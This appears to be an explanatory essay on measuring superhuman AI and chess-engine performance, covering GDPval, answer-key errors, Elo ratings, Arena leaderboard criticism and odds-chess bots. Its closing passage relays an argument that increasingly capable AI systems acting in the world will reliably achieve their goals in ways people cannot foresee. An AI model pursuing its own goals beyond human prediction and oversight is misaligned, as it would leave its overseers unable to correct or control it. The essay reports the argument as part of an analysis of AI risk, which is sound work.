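Developers fell far short of the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from that spring with the standard and found that developers gave many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could describe a weak baseline in full and still comply.

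### Blind comparison with expert work

Much professional work has no correct answer to compare with, so someone has to judge its quality. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) uses such judgments to score work on 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average and produces something like a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck.

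For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabeled work by a human and the models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best of the seven models in the original 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra later that year, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026.

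The 84.9% is the share of comparisons that GPT-5.5 won or tied, not a percentile or the share of a job it can do. Counting ties raises the score of both sides. If a quarter of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the model and the humans would each "win or tie" 62.5% of the time. The human version of each task came from an experienced professional, not the best in the field, so even 100% wouldn't make a model superhuman in the strict sense. The tasks also come with full instructions, while people at work often have to find out what the task is.

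Patwardhan and colleagues say that their measure has no upper limit, because once models beat the human work every time, a stronger model's work can replace it as the baseline. This keeps scores from bunching up at 100%, but the judges are still human, and two graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard and had no ties, each grader would be picking the better work about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71), and a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons.

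That isn't a firm limit, since graders presumably agree more when one version is clearly better. Grading is harder when both pieces of work are better than anything the grader could produce, because the grader may then go by whatever is easy to see, such as the layout. The original 2025 results show some sign of this risk, since Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on formatting and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The blinding was also imperfect, as Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

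### Errors in the answer key

An *answer key*, the set of answers that a test's makers treat as correct, removes the need to judge each response, but any mistakes in the key make the scores less accurate. If the key is wrong on 20 of a test's 1,000 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%.

A worse system can score higher. Let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the system's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

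score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

The perfect system has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 98%. Another system might be right on 99% of the sound questions and repeat every mistake in the key, perhaps because the mistakes are common misconceptions or because the key leaked into its training data. It would score 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.02, or 99.0%, one point more than the perfect system. A system must give 20 wrong answers to score 100%.

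Errors on this scale hardly mattered when the best models scored 50%, but they matter now that models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Nobody can tell from the 98% alone whether the missing 2% is due to the model's mistakes or to errors in the test.

Estimates of how many questions are faulty vary widely. Stanford HAI gives rates from 2% for the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 42% is probably the rate among the most suspicious questions, not the whole test. The vertical axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions ranked most suspicious by a detection method. Leading models also score above 90% on GSM8K, which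 would be very hard if two in five questions were invalid. The method behind the chart flags questions with unusual patterns in who answers them correctly, and experts then review them. At its best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method can help to clean up a test, as long as the experts can recognise the right answers.

### Systems that know more than the key

Manheim argues that human experts will not be able to score superhuman systems reliably. If researchers in 1970 had decided to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves, the method would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters were better than the programs. By the late 1990s it would have failed, because a program would have lost marks for finding a stronger move than the grandmaster expected. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other, but Manheim worries about fields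 like medicine, where experts write the answer key.

Manheim's example is an AI system that detects cancer on a scan where no human can. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans and find cancer in 100 of them. Another 10 patients have a cancer that no radiologist can see yet, but that doctors will be able to diagnose a year later.

| System | Score against the radiologists' key | Score after a year |
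|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the radiologists on every scan | 100% | 99% |
| Finds all 110 cancers | 99% | 100% |
| Finds the 100 visible cancers and flags 10 healthy people | 99% | 98% |

At first, the best system scores below one that copies the radiologists and the same as one that raises false alarms. Later diagnoses reverse the order. The main reply to Manheim is therefore that the answer key can be corrected where the truth eventually becomes known. Manheim accepts this but doubts that anyone would bother to check. That seems too pessimistic for cancer, where hospitals keep records and a developer with a better system would have a strong reason to check them. The reply is weaker for treatment. If a system recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they won't prescribe it, and there will be no outcome to check. A clinical trial could provide one, but only if someone took the recommendation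 seriously enough to run the trial.

Answer keys can also be more accurate than the people who take the test, so evaluators have more scope to measure performance above the human level than Manheim's chess example suggests. Someone writing a mathematics problem can build it from a known solution, and the makers of a picture test can study the photograph at full size. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models of one type gave the correct answer, but at most two of five people did under any of Kang and colleagues' viewing conditions. Because the key was correct, the models got credit for an answer that most people missed. Scoring becomes a problem when a system is more capable than the key's writers are with these advantages.

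### The width of the human range

How long a system takes to go from beating beginners to beating everyone depends partly on the gap in skill between beginners and the best humans. That gap is very wide in Atari games, where world records have a median score of 4,400%. In chess, machines took more than 25 years to get from decent club play to beating the world champion. Manheim notes that the program Mac Hack VI was already winning some tournaments around 1970, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

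Recent systems have improved much faster. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time bar exam takers and its successor, GPT-4, at the 62nd. On GDPval, the highest rate of wins and ties rose from 47.6% in the original tests to 84.9% about six months later. At the Mathematical Olympiad, AI scores rose from 28 points to a perfect 42 in two years.

Part of the difference comes from the units. Most people who take an exam score near the middle, so a modest gain there passes many of them. Going from 270 to 300 on the bar exam moves a first-time taker up 33 percentile points, while going from 340 to 370 adds six. The recent cases also cover less of the human range. GPT-4 passed the average bar candidate and GPT-5.5 passed a typical experienced professional, whereas Deep Blue had to beat the champion. Progress through the human range seems to have sped up, but these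 cases can't show by how much.

### How fast tests pass the human line

Stanford HAI's 2026 report charts each year's best scores on 11 tests, with the human baseline set at 100%. Models passed the baseline some time ago on older tests such as MMLU and ImageNet, an image recognition test. Since the previous year's report, they have also reached or come close to it on GPQA Diamond (doctorate-level science questions), AIME (mathematics problems) and MMMU (questions that combine text and images). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software bugs, the best score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

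The report was soon out of date. In it, the best model scores 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, up from about 12%. That is within six points of human performance, which implies a human baseline of about 72%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, which is above the human baseline if the revision left that baseline about the same. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

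When a test has no harder questions left, evaluators can still compare how efficiently people and models solve the ones it has. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup, where it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels, EconoTimes reported. It scored 62.7% in a more standard setup.

The height of a line above 100% on Stanford HAI's chart is a poor measure of how superhuman a model is, because it depends on how badly people did. If people average 95%, a perfect model can reach only 105% of the human baseline. The best model on LongBench v2 got 42% of the questions wrong but is at 107%.

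## Elo ratings and other ratings from head-to-head results

Chess players can find out who is better by playing each other, without an answer key. An *Elo rating* is a number calculated from the results of a player's games, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo devised the system, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Ratings of the same kind now rank chess engines and language models.

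### From results to ratings

The mathematics comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each player a positive strength and sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of two strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, the odds are 3 to 1 and A wins 75% of the time. For strengths *s* and *t*:

P(A beats B) = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

An Elo rating is a strength on a logarithmic scale. A's rating is *a* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*), so a player ten times as strong has 400 more points. Writing the strengths as 10^(*a*/400) and 10^(*b*/400), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first, gives the usual formula:

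expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player's expected score is 0.76 with a rating lead of 200 points and 0.91 with a lead of 400.

In practice nobody knows the ratings in advance, so they start from a guess and change after every game. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, gives the rule:

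new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

The constant *K* controls how fast ratings move. FIDE uses 40 for new players and 10 for established players above 2,400. With *K* at 10, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 5 points, and the opponent loses 5. Players whose ratings are too low score more than the formula predicts, so their ratings rise until the predictions roughly match their results.

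The formula uses only the difference *b* − *a*, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any predictions. Elo ratings therefore form an interval scale, at least for predicting results, and a player rated 2,800 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1,400.

### Measuring above the best human

Suppose a chess engine is rated 3,700. The highest rating a human has reached is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen achieved in May 2014. The gap is 818 points, so the engine's expected score against a player with that rating is 1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)), or about 0.99 points per game. In 100 games, the human would draw roughly two and lose the rest.

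Games against people are a poor way to compare engines this strong. Here are three engines, all well above the human record:

| Engine's rating | Expected score against a person rated 2,882 | Expected score against the 3,700 engine |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 92% | 9% |
| 3,500 | 97% | 24% |
| 3,700 | 99% | 50% |

The three engines' results are within seven percentage points of each other against the person, but clearly different against the strongest engine. Because the rules of chess determine who won, this method can keep separating engines that all beat every person, as long as each engine has opponents near its own level.

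If half the games are drawn, showing that one engine is 5 Elo points stronger than another takes about 9,000 games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* describes the usual solution, which is to run huge numbers of very fast games in parallel. However, an engine's lead in fast games doesn't carry over exactly to slow ones. The wiki also warns against replacing games with test positions that have one known best move, because engines that solve more of them don't necessarily win more games.

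### Two separate lists

The 818-point gap is meaningful only if the engine's rating and Carlsen's are on the same scale, and little guarantees that they are. People earn FIDE ratings by playing other people, while engines earn theirs on lists such as the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) by playing other engines. Berg studied 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 engine games, none of them between a human and an engine. If CCRL added 500 points to every engine's rating, the ratings would predict games between engines exactly as well as before, but the gap to Carlsen would grow from 818 to 1,318 points.

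Games between people and engines could put the human and engine rating lists on a common scale, but hardly anyone plays them seriously any more because the people lose. The links that exist are old or indirect. In one set of estimates on the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Blue's rating comes from its games against Garry Kasparov, and the rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, comes from its games against Stockfish. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, which puts it 58 points above him. But with only six games, Deep Blue could plausibly have been anywhere from 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger.

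The formula is also less accurate for mismatched players. Berg found that human underdogs do better than it predicts. When a player rated 2,400 has the white pieces against Carlsen, the formula gives an expected score of 6%, while a correction fitted to real games gives 15%. Moving first accounts for less than half of the difference, and Berg warns that the correction may be less accurate for someone as strong as Carlsen. Between engines, however, the favourite does better than the formula predicts. It isn't clear which correction would apply to a person playing an engine, so the 0.99 is a rough guess, although nobody doubts that the engine would win the match.

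### One-sided results and draws

If the engine wins all 1,000 games, no rating difference fits the results best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The results set a lower limit on the difference but no upper limit. If every game is a win or a loss, 1,000 straight wins show with 95% confidence that the difference is more than about 1,000 points, and 10,000 straight wins raise that limit to about 1,400.

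Head-to-head results determine a full set of finite ratings only if, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Ford proved this general condition in 1957, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites it.

Players of intermediate strength can meet this condition. A grandmaster sometimes beats a weak engine, which sometimes beats a better one, and so on up to engines rated 3,700. The model then adds up the rating gaps. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one participant gives an example in which A is rated 70 points above B, and B 70 points above C. A should score 60% against B, as should B against C, and A should score 69% against C. Over a long chain, errors in the individual gaps accumulate, and the total also depends on the assumption that gaps add up in this way.

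Draws cause nearly the opposite problem. Berg found that equally rated people draw 35% to 55% of their games and equally rated engines 46% to 84%, with more draws at higher ratings. An engine that wins 2 games out of 100 against another and draws the rest scores 51%, which gives it a lead of only 7 points. As engines improve and draw more, their ratings bunch together even if one of them is consistently better. The same Lichess discussion includes an estimate that the Elo curve begins to break down when equal engines draw more than about 70% of their games, and stops working at around 90%.

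Engine testers now avoid this by starting games from deliberately unbalanced positions. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the side with the advantage is about as likely to win as to draw. The engines play each position twice, once from each side. Suppose that in one pair of games out of four, the stronger engine wins from the better side and draws from the worse one, while the other pairs are tied. It scores 56%, which corresponds to a lead of 44 Elo points. From the normal starting position, the same two engines might be 7 points apart.

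Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The unbalanced games test how well an engine can win a better position or save a worse one, which is part of being good at chess, but they include positions that two strong engines would never reach against each other. Progress can look very different on the two scales. According to the Lichess participant, Stockfish has gained at most 5 points since version 14 from the normal starting position, where even perfect play would add little, while ratings from unbalanced positions have no theoretical limit.

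### Cycles

A single list of ratings also assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors and can fail in more serious games. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 75% of their games. If every pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by 25 percentage points.

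The ratings change if A and C hardly ever meet. A ends up 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C, so the formula predicts that A will score 90% against C, when the true figure is 25%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that the ratings still settle when there are cycles, but the values they settle on depend on how often each pair plays.

Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* with a family of three-player games. In one example, player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, player 1 gets 110 points and player 2 gets 45 + 95 = 140. Elo ranks players by their total points when everyone plays equally often, so player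 2 comes first despite losing to player 1 more often than not. A single rating can't distinguish player 2's greater skill at beating weak opponents from being better overall.

How much this matters for superhuman systems depends on how common cycles are among the strongest players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes an earlier finding that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with few cycles among beginners, many at medium skill and the fewest among the best players. This is encouraging for ratings of very strong engines, and chess seems mostly free of cycles, but the strategy game StarCraft II is not. Bertrand and colleagues note that the developers of one StarCraft program trained it against all its earlier versions to stop it from repeatedly relearning the same strategies.

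In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo, which keeps the ordinary rating and adds more numbers to represent cycles. Bertrand and colleagues instead split a table of results into simple components, each with two numbers per player, and proved that at most one component can be free of cycles. Their method predicted results in real games better than Elo did. But two numbers per player don't automatically give a ranking, which is what most people want from a rating.

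### The Arena leaderboard

People can compare language models head to head by voting on which of two answers is better. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks a winner. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

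Arena at first updated Elo scores after each vote and later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Updating after each game gives recent results more weight, which suits people because their skill changes. A released AI model usually stays the same, so it makes sense to fit all the votes together.

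In March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other. Stanford HAI gives scores of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the formula, a 22-point lead means winning 53% of the votes, counting ties as half. In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which means winning 76% of the votes.

The leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Arena (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both have 1,512. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led in March, has 1,503, so voters should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to it only 53% of the time.

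These scores are easy to misread as percentages. Stanford HAI reports that in March the top closed model led the best open-weight model, one with downloadable weights, by 49 points, which it also gives as "3.4%". A 49-point lead means voters should prefer the closed model 57% of the time. The 3.4% figure has no meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change it to 2.0% without changing the lead in points.

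An Arena score also cannot show that a model is superhuman. People vote on Arena, but none compete by writing answers, so there is no human baseline. Arena ratings are also not comparable to chess ratings, even when a model and a chess player are both rated 1,527.

### Private tests and uneven sampling

The main criticism of Arena concerns which results enter the ratings. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, examined two million votes. They found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, some would get lucky votes, and the best score would be too high.

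The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions of a model inflates its score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the two copies' error margins overlapped and that the simulation's numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks as new votes come in.

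Arena's figure is a much more plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good models should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above average. But an effect of that size isn't negligible when the top models are so close. On the November list, 11 extra points would lift the model in ninth place to third.

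Private testing also lets a company choose between versions that really differ. Arena considers this good because it helps companies find their best models. That's true if voters prefer the most capable version, but whether they do is in question.

The leading companies' models also appear more often. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Extra votes don't raise a rating by themselves, but they give the developer more of the users' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. Arena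 objects that an AI model, not people, judged this test. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get better at Arena's kind of request without getting better in general.

Ratings also become harder to compare as the mix of requests changes. The share of requests in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing, with no announcement. A retired model keeps a rating based on the old mix of requests, while its successors are rated on the new one.

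According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has since started marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it also began correcting for two biases in a new type of comparison, including one towards the answer on the left. These changes should make the scores reflect voters' preferences more accurately.

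### What voters can see

Voters' preferences depend partly on presentation. When Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The March 2026 scores include a similar adjustment, which can reduce the reward for long answers with many headings but can't correct for voters failing to notice a better argument.

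This limit matters more as models improve. A weaker chess player can lose to a brilliant move without understanding it, but on Arena someone has to recognise that one answer is better. Expert grading on GDPval has the same problem.

Everyday requests also hide differences that voters could see on harder ones. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes on the hardest 5% of requests and the two models are equal on the rest. It wins 52% of all votes, which gives it a lead of 14 rating points, compared with 382 on the hard requests alone. If voters recognise the better answer on only half of the hard requests and choose at random on the other half, the overall lead shrinks to 7 points. Arena has a separate ranking for expert-level requests, which made up 5.5% of the total when the ranking launched in November 2025, and reports that this ranking separates models more sharply.

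OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far votes and test scores can diverge. In September 2026 it tied for first place on an index that combines several tests, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In November no OpenAI model was among the top 15 on Arena's main list. In Arena's software and IT category, GPT-6 Astra ranks 15th with a rating of 1,527, 22 points behind the leader. The rankings alone don't show whether voters missed some of its strengths or care about things the tests leave out, such as tone.

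### Does 1,000-to-1 mean 1,000 times better?

Elo ratings don't support claims like "twice as good", but the Bradley–Terry strengths behind them seem to. These strengths have a true zero, the strength of a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. A lead of 1,200 Elo points corresponds to odds of 1,000 to 1, so if the model holds, the stronger player has 1,000 times the other's strength as the model defines it.

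Odds of 1,000 to 1 don't mean that the player is 1,000 times better, because the odds depend on the format of the contest. Someone who wins 60% of individual games, with no draws, has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the same two players, with their skill unchanged, play a match of 235 games and count only who wins the match, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

The problem is easier to see in running, where performance has a natural unit. Suppose two sprinters run 100 metres in about 10 seconds, and each one's times have a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. If one is faster by 0.22 seconds on average, or about 2%, that sprinter will win about 1,000 races for every one lost, because both runners are very consistent.

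According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, observed that a chess player's strength depends mainly on the quality of their worst moves. An engine that never blunders can beat a grandmaster almost every time, even if most of the grandmaster's moves are nearly as good. Conversely, the small leads on Arena don't prove that the models are nearly equal, because easy requests and inconsistent voters pull every result towards 50%.

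If the best engine gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly while its strength grows exponentially, by a third each year.

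## Handicap games, perfect play and the chess-engine comparison

When an engine wins every game against people, the results show that the gap is large but not how large. One way to measure the gap is to handicap the engine until the games are close. Another is to estimate how far the engine is from perfect play, which no player can exceed.

### Playing a piece down

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The Leela odds bots, which play on Lichess, are the best-known programs for this. Volunteers adapted them from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the published ideas behind AlphaZero, and trained versions to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers and reports most of their results, but the games are public.

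Ordinary engines are worse at giving odds because they look for moves that work against the best replies, and an engine without its queen usually has none. It needs moves that a person will probably answer badly. To teach a network to find such moves, the developers start with a strong network and train it on 100,000 to 500,000 new games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In each game, one side plays a piece down against a network that imitates people. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other.

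The search had to change too. An engine explores a tree of possible moves, and the longer it explores, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. At queen odds this hurts the engine's play, because the search eventually refutes every trick. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduces a search that stops updating how often it tries each of the opponent's replies once it has visited the position a set number of times, but keeps improving the engine's own moves. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the usual search won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move and 25% when it examined 20,000. Joshi's version won 58% and 82% at the same settings.

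These programs have beaten some of the best players in the world. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds in blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds per move (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games. Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, though he had White in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Getting a rook instead of a knight improved his score by about 200 Elo points, which surprised people who expected a much larger difference. But the two matches had only 30 games in total, and the bot ran on faster hardware in the second.

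### What thinking time changes

Most of these games were very fast. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that blitz proves little because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman answers that long games make cheating harder to detect and that few titled players will play them for small prizes. He accepts that the bots would perform several hundred Elo points worse at long time limits.

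There are some slower results to compare:

| Missing piece | Human's time (per game + per move) | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
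| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the Lenderman result. In three earlier matches against grandmasters at knight odds, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. The result of the January 2025 Benjamin match comes from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion that Blass (2025) joined. The knight-odds rows involve different opponents and versions of the bot, so they can't isolate the effect of time.

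The rook-odds rows allow a better comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a classical event on 29 November 2025, with prize money to make people play seriously. The bot scored 71% against opponents rated 2,166, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321, about the level of a FIDE Master. In blitz, it scored 75% against opponents rated 2,714, which corresponds to 2,909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the difference of nearly 600 points comes mostly from how long the humans had to think. Some of it may also arise because the Jerusalem players, mostly aged 12 to 23, were probably better than their ratings.

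Leela was close to superhuman at rook odds in three-minute games but far from it in classical games. Kaufman estimates that a classical match would be fair for a human rated about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds.

Even one extra second per move can matter in a handicap game. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot over 30 consecutive games. The bot started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games, most played with three minutes and no added time. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, after several other grandmasters had failed. A second challenge, at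 odds of two knights, began on 21 March.

### What a handicap measures

Handicapping the engine makes an otherwise hopeless contest informative, but how much skill a knight handicap offsets depends on the time limit and on how well the engine has learned to play without the knight. Leela's results in odds games improved greatly between 2024 and 2026 because its developers trained it for them, so they don't show that engines' lead over people in ordinary chess grew at the same rate.

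The two skills can conflict. Searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 makes an ordinary engine stronger from the normal starting position, but in Joshi's test it made the engine weaker at queen odds. A specialised bot's handicap therefore measures how well it exploits human mistakes, which is related to general chess strength but distinct from it.

### The rating of perfect play

Nobody has a perfect chess player to test engines against, but it may be possible to limit how high its rating could be. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, makes such an argument in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a strategy "top-class" if it would score at least 25% against any possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. By the Elo formula, an expected score of 25% corresponds to a rating gap of

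400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points

If Stockfish is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, so no higher than the 3,800s. Regan uses 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

He considers it plausible that the best engines are top-class if they have two hours per game and vary their moves a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew the program could steer it into a position where it makes a mistake. But nobody has shown that they are top-class, and the answer depends heavily on the 25% figure. If Stockfish could score only 1% against a perfect player, the gap would be about 800 points.

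Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from human games. He measured how players' moves improve with their ratings and extrapolated the trends to perfection. A player who always matched the analysis engine's first choice would be rated above 5,000. On one fit, a player who made no errors would be rated 3,193, which is lower than today's engines. The engine that judged the moves played at only about 3,100 to 3,200, so Regan warns against relying on estimates above 3,100 from these data alone.

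A far looser limit comes from imagining a player who moves at random. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, that a game lasts 40 moves, and that each position has 35 legal moves, at least one of which keeps the draw. The random player then draws with a probability of at least (1/35)⁴⁰, and a draw is worth half a point:

gap ≤ 400 × log₁₀(2 × 35⁴⁰) ≈ 24,800 points

Random players have ratings near the bottom of the scale, so perfect play would be rated at most about 25,000. This limit isn't firm, because a perfect player could make the game last longer, and with 64 moves the same calculation gives a rating gap of nearly 40,000. The calculation also applies the Elo formula to odds so extreme that no set of games could test it.

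*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) argues for a rating limit near 4,000. Friedel thinks chess is a draw and a player of about that strength can always force one, so nobody can win enough games against it to get a much higher rating. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but he doesn't show how he calculated the figure of 4,000. One reader extrapolated the rising share of draws in engine games and got a limit of 3,700 to 3,800. Another extrapolation of draw rates doesn't reach 100% until about 5,200, so this method does little to settle where the limit is.

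There is also more than one way to play perfectly. In a drawn position, many moves may keep the draw. A player who picks among them at random never loses but may rarely make the game difficult for the opponent, while another might choose the drawing move that is hardest to answer. Kaufman similarly writes in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is the one with the higher expected result against the actual opponent. Two perfect players could therefore have very different ratings, depending on how often they beat imperfect ones.

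### Exploitability

For some games, researchers can measure the distance from perfect play directly. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than perfect play when each faces its toughest opponent. That opponent knows the strategy in full, though not the outcome of any random choices it makes. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the average result of strategy *s* against strategy *t*, and *v* is the best average result that any strategy can guarantee, then

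exploitability of *s* = *v* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*)

In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, a player who randomly chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, so their exploitability is zero. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 25 cents a round to an opponent who always plays paper.

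Exploitability has a true zero and a natural unit, and measuring it requires no human participants. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta calculated a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even the best possible opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against it. Chess has far too many positions for this calculation. Regan's 25% is effectively a guess about exploitability, because if perfect play scores 0.5 points per game, a top-class engine gives up at most 0.25.

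A strategy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily win much from weaker players. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. The odds bots, by contrast, win many games by exploiting human mistakes, but the same moves would do worse against perfect replies.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that is generally far more capable than people, often use chess engines to explain what it would be like to face one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves without being at least as good at chess themselves, but "it's easy to predict that it will win." They expect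 that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what the systems will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess have vastly many consequences, and that a better player knows more of them. If Stockfish makes a move that looks like a mistake, the observer should suspect that it works for a reason they haven't seen.

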